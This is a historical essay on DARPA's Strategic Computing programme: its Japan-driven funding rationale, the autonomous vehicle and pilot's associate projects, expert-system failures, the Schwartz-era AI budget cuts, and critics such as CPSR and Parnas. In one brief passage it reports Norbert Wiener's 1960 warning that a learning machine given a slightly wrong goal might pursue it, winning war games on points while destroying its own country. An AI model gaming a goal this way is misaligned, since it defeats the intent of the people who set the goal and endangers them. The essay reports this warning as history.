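Robert Cooper had become DARPA's director that July, at the start of Ronald Reagan's defence buildup. Cooper's boss, Richard DeLauer, told him that Reagan planned to double the defence budget in five years. Shortly after taking office, Reagan had asked for $32.6 billion for 1982 on top of the increase Jimmy Carter had already recommended. That addition was more than 50 times what DARPA would later request for the first five years of Strategic Computing.

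Kahn suggested a big computing programme to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its own. They then toured the country to test the idea. Computer companies showed little interest, but university researchers were enthusiastic. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, was already alarmed about Japan. He recalled that he "got on the horn and started screaming", wrote to the heads of computer companies and began working with Cooper and Kahn. IPTO had long funded his laboratory.

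### A change of rival

In September 1982 Kahn wrote his first full proposal, requesting between $648 million and $730 million over six years and giving competition with Japan as the reason. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on this kind of AI technology, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". The proposal was an appendix to IPTO's papers for the 1984 budget review, so Strategic Computing was already in the budget process before the best-known American book about the Japanese threat came out in 1983.

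By May 1983 Kahn had produced a longer version in which the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival, though he still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". Reagan had announced his missile defence plan two months earlier, and Cooper wanted a proposal that was plainly about defence.

DARPA's final plan, *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983. Its executive summary and introduction do not mention Japan, although its subtitle, "New-Generation Computing Technology", obviously echoes the name of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Both sections justify the programme by citing "critical problems in defense" and American economic strength.

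All three versions centred on chips, parallel computers and AI. The rival changed within a year while the research stayed much the same, which suggests that Kahn and Cooper chose the rival to suit their readers. Kahn may have been sincerely worried about Japan in 1982, but he had already wanted the money for three years, so the worry was probably not his main reason.

### What Cooper made Kahn promise

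Kahn wanted to strengthen research in general and trusted that military uses would follow. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition across North America, whose leaders could not have said before they set out what they would find. Cooper thought a plan presented this way would never get through Congress. He had sounded out influential members and their aides, who told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million needed a clear, hard-hitting case. He wanted the plan to name specific military machines and give dates for them.

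In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist DARPA had just hired from Xerox, to rewrite the plan. Kahn found her version "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to add the timelines Cooper wanted, but only if the document named no author. To get the dates, he asked experts how far their fields could go in five or ten years with enough money. He asked them not to promise the impossible, but most came from the community that DARPA already funded, so they had a reason to be optimistic.

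The finished plan had one application for each of the armed services. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help with navigation, communications and tactics, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. The May version had proposed an underwater vehicle instead, which would have left the Army without an application.

The vehicle was supposed to cover 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, plan its own route, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. It needed an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. One rule might be "if the ground ahead is too steep, look for another route". A rule "fires" when the program examines it and responds. The planners estimated what the vehicle would need, and Roland and Shiman compare those estimates with the systems of the time:

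| | Systems in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | about 2,000 | about 6,500 |
| Rules fired per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |

The expert system needed only about three times as many rules, but it had to apply them 70 to 140 times as fast. The vision system needed a computer between 250 and 3,300 times as powerful. All of this had to fit into 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt.

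The trade paper Electronic News reported in March 1984 that Cooper had made similar promises in person to the House Armed Services Committee, describing computers that would understand connected speech and have up to 10,000 times the capability of existing ones. He said the future military balance "could well depend" on them. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied the story to an online discussion group and asked whom Cooper was worried about, since everyone knew that Soviet computing was backward.

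Garvey argues that AI researchers began to invoke threats because funders no longer believed their promises. A threat could indeed persuade people who doubted the field, but promises still mattered in 1983. The October plan made many, and they were more exact than Simon and Newell's had been. IPTO's budget had also been growing for two years before Japan's announcement, perhaps partly because expert systems had started to do work that companies would pay for.

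### Feigenbaum's warning

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had pioneered expert systems in chemistry and medicine. At the Tokyo conference in October 1981, he gave an invited speech that praised the Japanese project and called for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, he then returned home and began visiting computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

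In 1983 Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a nation's wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so it had to build an industry that sold knowledge. If its project succeeded, Japan could become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and the United States would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to respond with a large national project, which they called essential to national defence.

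Creative Computing (1984) reported to American readers that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million in seed money over the decade and to involve several hundred top scientists. Companies would match that sum or perhaps contribute twice as much, bringing the total to between $900 million and $1.35 billion. The project ended up with less money and fewer scientists than reported.

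John McCarthy was sceptical of the alarm. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. He thought Western scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their own governments. He expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines for logic, which was ordinary engineering. But when he visited the institute and asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, he was told "no-one".

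McCarthy also warned against copying the Apollo moon programme. Apollo's managers could plan the whole project because it did not depend on new scientific discoveries, and they cut whatever was not in the plan. In AI, nobody knew which research would matter. He credited Feigenbaum and McCorduck with being careful on this point. A few months later DARPA produced a plan with ten years of milestones, though it warned that the timelines were not a fixed schedule.

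The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in another review that the Japanese ambitions were nearly the same as those Simon and Newell had announced in 1958. He thought it odd to assume that Japan would build in ten years the machines that Americans had failed to build in 25.

Roland and Shiman write that the computer community derided Feigenbaum as an alarmist, a "chicken little". Not everyone can have agreed, since Dertouzos had been giving much the same warning. Members of Congress took Feigenbaum seriously. In June 1983 he told the House science committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". He recommended DARPA, which had paid for much of his research, as one of the agencies that could answer the Japanese challenge, and compared it to Japan's MITI.

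### Selling it to Congress

In April 1983, two months before Feigenbaum testified, Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, was pressing DARPA to spend more. He told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and reminded him of what Japan had done to the American car industry. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year of Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended "a substantially higher" amount.

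Cooper had been told that he was asking for too little, and he took full advantage of it. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said in a 1994 interview. He had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress, and had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. Yet he and Kahn had concluded from their visit that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper thought they mainly wanted machines that could translate languages.

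His admission is good evidence because it reflects badly on him, and it is more specific than most claims about influence because he says which argument he used with whom. He and his colleagues told researchers first about new money for equipment and basic work, and told the armed services about weapons. Peter Denning, a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, described a similar division, saying that fear of foreign competitors could "sell the research part" while new defence systems would win over the Pentagon. Most researchers welcomed the programme, although one new group protested against its military aims.

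Feigenbaum later claimed that the book had "a huge influence", but he explained this more narrowly, saying that it "got congressional staffs behind that" and helped to sell the project. This fits what Cooper remembered. It does not mean that the book gave Kahn the idea, and Battista, a staff member, may already have believed what Feigenbaum told him. Concern about Japan had grown over cars and microchips before AI became part of it.

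### The companies' own response

American companies reacted to Japan by funding research themselves. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, partly in response to Dertouzos's warnings. They created the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of competing companies that did joint research on software, computer design and chip packaging. Members paid $150,000 to join, later $1 million, and then funded the projects that interested them. For three years, only companies that had funded a project could use its patents.

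MCC opened in September 1983, and by 1985 its research budget was approaching $70 million, about what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing that year. Many founding members did not want government money because of the red tape. IBM and AT&T stayed out, possibly because the Justice Department had recently investigated both under antitrust law.

The companies behind MCC had been planning it since early 1982 and had formed it by January 1983. Garvey therefore gets the order wrong in presenting MCC, along with Strategic Computing, as a response that came within months of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the programming language, also gets the order wrong. It credits MCC to new laws that let companies share research, but Congress did not relax the competition laws for such ventures until 1984.

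MCC is probably a clearer example than Strategic Computing of alarm about Japan attracting funding. Norris was responding to a warning, and the defence buildup does not explain why private companies would pool their research. But the money came from companies, which had more direct reasons than Congress to worry about Japanese competitors.

### Brooks and Everett

In January 1983 DeLauer asked the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, to study military uses for the new computers. Cooper paid for the study from DARPA's budget, and one of its purposes was to win support for the programme inside the Defense Department. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist with a Nobel Prize, led the study.

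The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) called DARPA's choice of three specific problems "absolutely right". It also compared a laboratory demonstration, which might need 100 rules and could take a day to respond, with a system that soldiers' lives depended on, which might need 10,000 rules and have to respond in a second. Faster computers could help with the response time, but people still had to write the rules. The group warned that writing them might cost more than everything else combined, because it meant understanding the human behaviour the machine was supposed to imitate.

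Two members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, had deeper doubts. They thought AI was less ready than DARPA believed. Brooks had led the development of the software for IBM's System/360 computers and now headed the computer science department at the University of North Carolina. Everett ran the MITRE Corporation and had helped build the country's air defence computers.

Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He would rather have backed powerful small computers, which the market was already improving. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their own problems more than they needed faster machines.

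Brooks and Everett were right to doubt the applications, and Brooks was right about small computers. But their criticism had little chance of changing the decision. They wrote in March and May 1984, after Congress had approved the first year's money, and the full study did not appear until that December. DeLauer also had not asked the group to consider competition with Japan, so it never assessed the argument that did most to win support for the programme in Congress.

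### What Congress paid for

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, but set yearly figures only for the first three. The table compares its plan with the programme's actual funding, in millions of dollars, according to Roland and Shiman.

| Fiscal year | Plan of October 1983 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 49 |
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | not set | 102 |
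| 1988 | not set | 132 |
| **Five years** | **about 600** | **about 456** |

The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The programme received about three-quarters of the planned sum over the five years. Much of the shortfall in 1985 came from moving research on a new chip material to Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress was cutting budgets to reduce the deficit. Spending did not reach the often-quoted $1 billion until 1993.

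DARPA funded Strategic Computing with new money, without cutting its existing computing budget, whereas most or all of Britain's Alvey money was not new. No researcher had to lose a grant to pay for Strategic Computing, which helps to explain why so few researchers objected.

Much less of the programme's money went to AI than the publicity suggested. Roland and Shiman report that AI received 13% of the first-year budget, or about $6.4 million. Military applications received 15% and chips 30%. The National Research Council's figures for AI research include the programme's whole first-year budget, so they evidently count spending on chips and computers as well. Funding for IPTO's AI projects under the programme had grown to about $23 million by 1987, still less than a quarter of the total.

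### Existence, size or ease of approval?

The public alarm of 1983 seems to have had little effect on the programme's size. Kahn's 1982 request came to between $108 million and $122 million a year, and the final plan came to about $120 million a year. In between, Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their book, Feigenbaum testified and Battista asked DARPA to think bigger. Congress then gave the programme $49 million for its first year, slightly less than Cooper had asked for. Japan's project may still have influenced Kahn's original figure, because he was comparing American spending with Japanese plans when he wrote it.

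The alarm almost certainly made approval easier. Cooper said he used it, and Battista's reaction shows that it influenced at least one important person. The size of the effect is impossible to measure, because DARPA had a good reputation in Congress and nobody there seems to have opposed the programme. The effect also didn't last. For 1986 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended cutting $42 million from a $142 million request, although Japan's project was still running. Three senators got the money restored, but general budget cuts then removed much of it.

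It is harder to say whether the programme would have existed without Japan. Paul Losleben, a DARPA manager, contradicted what he called the "party line" and said that without the Fifth Generation project "Strategic Computing would never have happened". He worked on the programme and had no book of his own to promote, which makes his account more credible.

Supporters of other defence programmes won large sums without pointing to Japan's AI project. In 1979 the Pentagon started a programme to speed up military chips and planned to spend $320 million on it over six years. Fear of Japanese chip makers had helped to start that programme, but Japan had not yet announced any AI project. Reagan's missile defence programme began with about $400 million of new money, eight times Strategic Computing's first budget, on top of existing research. Its supporters were worried about the Soviet Union, and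 they also had the president's backing, which Kahn did not have.

Kahn would probably have got more money even without the alarm about Japan, because defence spending was rising and IPTO's budget was already recovering. But the money might well have come as a series of ordinary increases rather than as a billion-dollar programme with a public promise of a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield.

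## Did broken promises end the American boom of the 1980s?

In 1984, when Strategic Computing was in its first year and large companies were rushing to set up AI groups, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether the boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced the panel and described a worst case for the next five years, though he did not think it was likely. Strategic Computing's vehicles would fail to roll, Japan would give up on computing, every start-up would fail and big companies would lose interest. Nobody could then get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

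In the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the panellists disagreed about whether disappointment would cost the field money. Roger Schank of Yale expected the trouble to start in big companies. Many had staffed their AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. He thought that when those groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department.

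John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built one of the first commercially useful expert systems, doubted that broken promises would end the boom. He thought customers who had expected too much would learn what the technology could do, and would keep paying if some of it helped them. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, predicted that some computer makers and expert-system companies would fail, but he expected enough successes to keep government money coming.

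An archived version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives a different account, in which pessimism spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, and Schank and Marvin Minsky gave the warning. But Minsky was not one of the panellists, and Schank told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant".

### The vehicle that passed its tests

Strategic Computing's best-known promise was a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and the programme did produce one that could drive itself. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built it and tested it near Denver. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of paved road in just under 18 minutes. In the summer of 1987, according to Roland and Shiman, it became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country on a route it had chosen itself. By that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, four more than DARPA required, and steered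 around plastic rubbish bins.

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was still far from the 1983 goal of crossing open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The main difficulty was vision. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac disrupted its vision system, and the engineers found no single road-following method that worked everywhere. A plan drafted in 1987 dropped some of the original targets for computer vision.

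The day after the November demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time looking for existing techniques to get it through the next demonstration. DARPA then abandoned the milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for other researchers.

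Kanade was not a neutral judge, because his university was developing its own vehicle, Navlab, with DARPA money. But there were other reasons to stop the project. The test bed cost $3 million to $4 million a year and few researchers used it. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would be too easy a target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

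The vehicle lost its funding even though it met its yearly targets. Meeting them had crowded out the research that the larger promise depended on. The dated milestones, meant to win over Congress, turned out to be a poor way to run the research.

The Air Force's "pilot's associate" also suffered after a good result. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed gave an impressive demonstration, although a rival team did badly. Soon afterwards DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and build a system that would work in an existing aircraft with existing computers. A presidential commission had urged the agency to produce more prototypes, and politicians wanted results. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, said the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had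 entered service by the end of the decade.

The Navy's battle management project did much better. By 1987 one of its expert systems took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the Pacific Fleet's staff about 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

### The market for expert systems

DARPA also wanted a general-purpose expert system, and the failure to build one was probably the programme's clearest broken promise. The system was meant to reason about any subject once people had added the rules for it. The original aim was for it to hold 30,000 rules and fire 12,000 of them a second. DARPA hired two young Californian companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, with first contracts of about $1.8 million and $1.3 million. By 1987 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, was describing the goal as 10,000 rules or more. Teknowledge's product was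 late, did less than planned and did not sell. IntelliCorp improved its existing software but never built the general system.

The commercial market was failing for related reasons. According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their own business, but many companies were selling empty "shells". Writing the rules accounted for most of the cost, as the Defense Science Board had warned. The finished systems were also unreliable outside their narrow subjects and could not learn.

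Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* gives the example of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which used John McDermott's expert system to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans for computers. DEC said that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost less than $6 million a year, so DEC probably still saved much more than it spent. Few other companies could afford such a team or had a task that offered such large savings.

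The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI research's main programming language, Lisp, collapsed too. Their makers lost customers because ordinary workstations had become fast and much cheaper. The collapse is weak evidence about whether AI worked, since researchers could now run their programs on workstations.

Roland and Shiman think these commercial failures helped turn opinion against AI at DARPA. Schank had predicted something similar, though he expected company presidents to complain to the Pentagon, while Roland and Shiman describe disappointed investors.

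### Did Schwartz cut AI "deeply and brutally"?

Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. Pamela McCorduck, Feigenbaum's co-author, later wrote that Schwartz cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". Roland and Shiman give AI budgets for only some years. This table shows three overlapping budgets in millions of dollars.

| Budget | Before | After | Change |
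|---|---|---|---|
| All AI and robotics in the computing office | 47 (1987) | under 31 (1989) | down by over a third |
| Basic AI research | about 35 | 22 (a year later) | down 37% |
| Expert systems | 5.2 (1988) | 3 (1990) | down 42% |

Adjusted for the roughly 9% rise in American consumer prices, the office's AI funding fell about 40% between 1987 and 1989.

"Brutally" describes Schwartz's manner better than his budgets. On his first trip to the west coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and had researchers stand at the other end, one at a time, and justify their funding in 15 minutes. Richard Fikes of IntelliCorp called it "Kafkaesque". But Schwartz let the expert-system contracts continue with less money until 1990. He increased funding for speech recognition and Navlab, and began funding work on neural networks and machine learning. His successor, Barry Boehm, who arrived in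 November 1989, restored the money Schwartz had cut from AI.

### Why he cut it

General budget pressure explains the cuts of 1986 much better than the cuts to AI after 1987. In December 1985 a new law required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Reagan exempted his missile defence programme, which left larger cuts for the rest of the Defense Department. DARPA's computing budget fell 31% between January and July 1986. Strategic Computing's AI research lost only about 8% that year, while its research on new computer designs lost more than a third. After 1987, AI lost money even though Strategic Computing's total budget rose 29% in 1988. That total had fallen below $100 million by 1990, so budget pressure may have contributed to the later cuts.

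In November 1987, DARPA's leaders wanted to know what AI had accomplished and how to measure its progress, according to two of the agency's AI managers. The managers asked the field's professional association to help them answer.

Schwartz had a different objection, one that researchers could not have met by keeping their promises. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he had argued that AI had found no general principles and that expert systems worked through clever programming for narrow subjects. He compared the pursuit of AI to rowing to the moon, where adding more rowers would not help. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him measurements of their progress over three years, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas".

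Schwartz may also have been favouring the subject he knew best. He had helped design a parallel computer at New York University, and he moved money from AI to software, tools and networks for such machines. He had good reasons, because parallel computers were becoming much faster while work on the general-purpose expert system was making no progress.

Still, AI had not changed enough in two years to explain both the cut and the recovery on its own. The choice of director mattered a great deal, and so did Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had recruited Schwartz and pressed him to cut further. Robert Simpson, one of the AI managers, later changed Fields's mind, partly with a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage. Fields restored much of the money for basic AI research in 1991. Boehm had been sceptical of AI too, but Feigenbaum, McCarthy,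 Schank and others visited him and argued that the field depended on DARPA's money.

Schwartz's low opinion of the whole field explains the size and timing of the cuts better than any particular missed goal does, though the failure of expert systems probably made AI funding easier to cut.

### Promises that could be tested

Speech recognition kept its support. In 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised a vocabulary of 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, but took ten times as long as the speaker. By the autumn of 1989 a system with the same vocabulary could recognise any speaker's words with 94% accuracy at nearly the speed of speech. Roland and Shiman write that the research exceeded its 1983 targets, which included a vocabulary of 10,000 words. But they also report that in 1990 the programme's manager was still aiming for 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993, which is hard to reconcile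 with that claim. Still, progress was steady, and it was easy to see because DARPA gave all the teams the same recordings at annual meetings and compared their scores.

The programme on understanding written and typed English also beat its targets, according to Roland and Shiman, but by 1990 it had ended and DARPA had moved some of its work into the speech programme. Meeting targets was therefore not enough to keep a programme going. Roland and Shiman link Schwartz's support for the speech programme to its progress towards standard tests. In the 1970s, by contrast, speech researchers had arguably met their targets but lost their funding after a dispute about how to test their systems.

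These cases suggest that a kept promise helps most when everyone has agreed in advance how to check it. The Army's vehicle also had public tests, but they measured whether one company could get through a demonstration, so officials learned little from them about whether computer vision was improving. Having a customer also helped. Schwartz continued to support an AI system for planning land battles, apparently in part because the Army was enthusiastic about it.

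South Korean funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Korean officials could have read about the American failures, so those failures did not by themselves force a government to cut funding. But South Korea was probably starting from a much smaller base, and it may have wanted to catch up regardless of what happened at DARPA.

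### A different promise

As AI lost ground, Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's work on parallel computers, adopted the new goal of building a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. Anyone could check whether a computer had reached that speed, and engineers had a fair idea of how to reach it. DARPA and other agencies developed this goal into a federal programme for high-performance computing, which was aimed at problems such as weather prediction and drug design and left out AI. For 1992, the White House requested $638 million for this kind of computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before.

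DARPA published no annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988, and Fields, by then the agency's director, did not mention the programme by name when he testified on the budget in March 1990. The programme ended almost unnoticed on 30 June 1993. Roland and Shiman complain that, after it had spent $1 billion, Congress never asked what had become of the promise of machine intelligence. Congress does not seem to have punished DARPA for breaking that promise, and it supported more spending on a different one.

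Haigh goes too far in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* when he writes that by the end of the decade the AI winter was happening "just as described" in 1984. The vehicle project had ended and many start-ups were failing, but Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived, DARPA was still spending tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, and Japan had not given up on computing.

### The present boom

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current boom in large language models. He puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion a year in 1985, and cites more than $252 billion in corporate investment in AI in 2024. His main lesson is that researchers should be careful about their claims, because he thinks excitement about expert systems led to cuts in both research funding and commercial investment.

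He describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short of people's expectations and the money disappears. In "realism", people learn what the technology is good for and use it as one part of larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He thinks expert systems ended in disillusionment, but he also says that database companies built rule-based methods into their products, which sounds more like realism. Writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, he thought an explosion was possible but not the most likely outcome. AI has advanced a great deal since then.

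DARPA's record supports only part of Senator's lesson. More careful claims might have spared the expert-system companies some of their trouble, but they would not have answered Schwartz's complaint that the field had no new ideas. Funding has also changed since the late 1980s, when one official could cut a third of the AI budget at the field's main American funder. Companies now pay for far more of the work, so a loss of investor confidence would probably do more damage than a sceptical official could.

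## Did warnings that AI is dangerous cut its funding before 2023?

No government is known to have cut AI research before 2023 because of warnings that AI was dangerous. The officials who cut AI funding in the 1970s and 1980s thought the field was achieving too little, while other people were warning that AI might become too powerful or that governments would trust it too much. In the best-documented case, such warnings may even have helped the programme they criticised.

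### Wiener, "cybernation" and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in Science, he argued that a machine that learns may find strategies its makers did not foresee, and may act too fast for anyone to stop it. If its makers gave it a slightly wrong goal, it would pursue that goal anyway. A machine trained on war games, for example, might win on points with a strategy that destroyed its own country.

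No funder is known to have reacted to Wiener's warning. ARPA opened its computing office two years after the warning and was soon paying for AI research at his own university. The lack of a known reaction is weak evidence that the warning had no effect on funding, because few histories of the field have used the agencies' records. But Wiener had publicly refused military work since 1947, so defence officials had little reason to treat him as an adviser.

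The alarm about "cybernation" reached many more people. President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the major domestic challenge of the 1960s, and a government bibliography listed more than 800 publications on automation and related changes from 1956 to 1963, as Garvey reports. So the government was already worried when the Triple Revolution group petitioned President Johnson in 1964, and the petition can't have been the only reason he set up a national commission that year.

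The commission reported in 1966 that automation was destroying particular jobs without causing general unemployment. Its best-known proposals, public jobs and a minimum income, did not concern computing research. ARPA's support for AI grew during these years.

Garvey argues that the AI pioneers' promises helped cause the alarm. Herbert Simon said that machines would soon be able to do every job in an organisation, which could encourage a general to fund research but also worry a trade unionist. According to Garvey, the alarm faded in the late 1960s when people saw that the promises were not coming true.

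Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should never hand certain decisions, such as a judge's, to a computer, however capable it became. He also attacked research on speech recognition, which he thought would mainly help governments listen in on telephone calls.

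DARPA's speech understanding programme ended the same year Weizenbaum's book was published, but Licklider, who had run DARPA's computing office until 1975, blamed the programme's end on the lack of an impressive device. No funder is known to have reacted to the book.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In October 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started an electronic mailing list about computers and nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which became a non-profit organisation in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced his missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) tells CPSR's history from archives and interviews. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had worked on an early air defence computer system. The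 Xerox laboratory suited critics of military research because they could do computer research there without asking DARPA for money.

CPSR objected to Strategic Computing partly because it expected the programme to produce weapons that chose their own targets. DARPA described its self-driving vehicle as a reconnaissance machine, but CPSR members asked how soon it would become a robot tank. They also asked who would write its rules of engagement and how it would recognise women and children in its path. Roland and Shiman report that Weizenbaum called the vehicle "a sort of traveling free fire zone". Because DARPA had designed the programme so that research on chips and software would feed into the military applications, CPSR argued that even researchers who took the money for basic work would be helping to build the weapons.

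CPSR also argued that AI was too unreliable for such decisions. Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984 that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Programmers can prepare a system only for situations they have thought of, and a nuclear war would probably produce others. Ornstein and his colleagues concluded that nobody should use AI to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

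Borning (1987) wrote that the American early warning system had already mistakenly reported approaching Soviet missiles several times. If the United States adopted a policy of firing as soon as it had a warning, or built a defence that had to hit missiles just after launch, people might not have time to notice the next false alarm.

At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, whether the president would have time to make an informed decision before a missile defence system fired. Cooper called Tsongas's argument spurious. Biden told him he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". Cooper privately opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative because he did not think it could work.

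CPSR's leaders debated whether to say that computerised weapons were wrong or that they would not work. Smith, the group's first president, preferred to say they would not work, and that argument dominated CPSR's early publications. So CPSR mainly warned that AI was dangerous because it worked poorly. Ornstein complained that the field had been "full of false promises and hype", which is close to what Lighthill had written in 1972. An official who agreed with CPSR would have had a reason to doubt the research as well as the weapons.

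### How the Pentagon took it

Roland and Shiman write that CPSR's opposition "had enhanced [Strategic Computing's] credibility in the Pentagon". Their only source is a 1994 interview with Lynn Conway, who had rewritten the plan for Cooper and then helped to run the programme. She was close to the events but was recalling them ten years later, and as a manager she may have liked to think that her critics had helped her. Roland and Shiman cite no general or admiral who said the same.

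Her claim is plausible, though. Cooper had to persuade the armed services that the research would lead to weapons, and CPSR was publicly saying that it would. According to Roland and Shiman, officers also saw "walking war machines" in the plan, but they liked the prospect. CPSR had no reason to exaggerate the programme's military value on DARPA's behalf, so officers may have found its warnings more convincing than DARPA's own publicity.

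CPSR's opposition probably did not help get the programme approved. Congress approved the first year's money six weeks after DARPA finished its plan, and CPSR published its main criticisms in 1984 and 1985. Any later effect on the armed services must have been limited, because the Army showed little interest in the self-driving vehicle that CPSR had attacked most.

There is no sign that CPSR reduced the programme's budget, which more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. The budget still fell short of DARPA's plan, but none of the known reasons involved CPSR.

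CPSR was also small. Its membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89, according to Finn and DuPont, and its early rules barred it from lobbying for particular laws. The largest gift it ever received, $275,000 in 1990 for work on civil liberties, was less than Strategic Computing had spent each day in 1988.

CPSR seems to have had more success against the FBI. In the late 1980s the FBI planned to expand its national crime database, and CPSR argued that the new system would invade privacy and flag innocent people. Finn and DuPont write that the FBI dropped the database because of CPSR's analysis, but their source is a message from CPSR's own president. The FBI still runs the database, so it can only have dropped part of the expansion. If CPSR did cause this, it did so by criticising a specific feature of a system whose errors were easy to explain.

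### David Parnas resigns

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, was harder to dismiss as a peace campaigner because he had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to defence research. The SDI office had put him on a panel advising it on the computers that would manage a battle against incoming missiles. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent the office eight short essays explaining why nobody could build trustworthy software for the system.

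Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, pointed out that the programmers of missile-defense software would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. The software would run on a network that might already have lost some of its computers and sensors, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war.

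Military software normally becomes reliable because people correct it while it is in use. Parnas described programmers being flown out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war would end before programmers could make such corrections.

He did not expect AI to help. He doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so an expert system might have no expert to copy. He also thought the method was dangerous, because programmers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed and ended up with a program whose behaviour nobody could predict.

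John McCarthy replied in a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that "no law of computer science" ruled out checking even the most complex programs. The lack of such a law weakened the critics' case. According to *Speaking as scientists*, a paper comparing the physicists and computer scientists who opposed SDI, the physicists could appeal to physical laws, while the computer scientists had to argue from the complexity of the system and the way people write software. Parnas could draw on long experience, but SDI's supporters could answer that better methods were coming. The rest of the panel concluded that suitable software could be achievable within several years, although it considered battle management the hardest problem in SDI.

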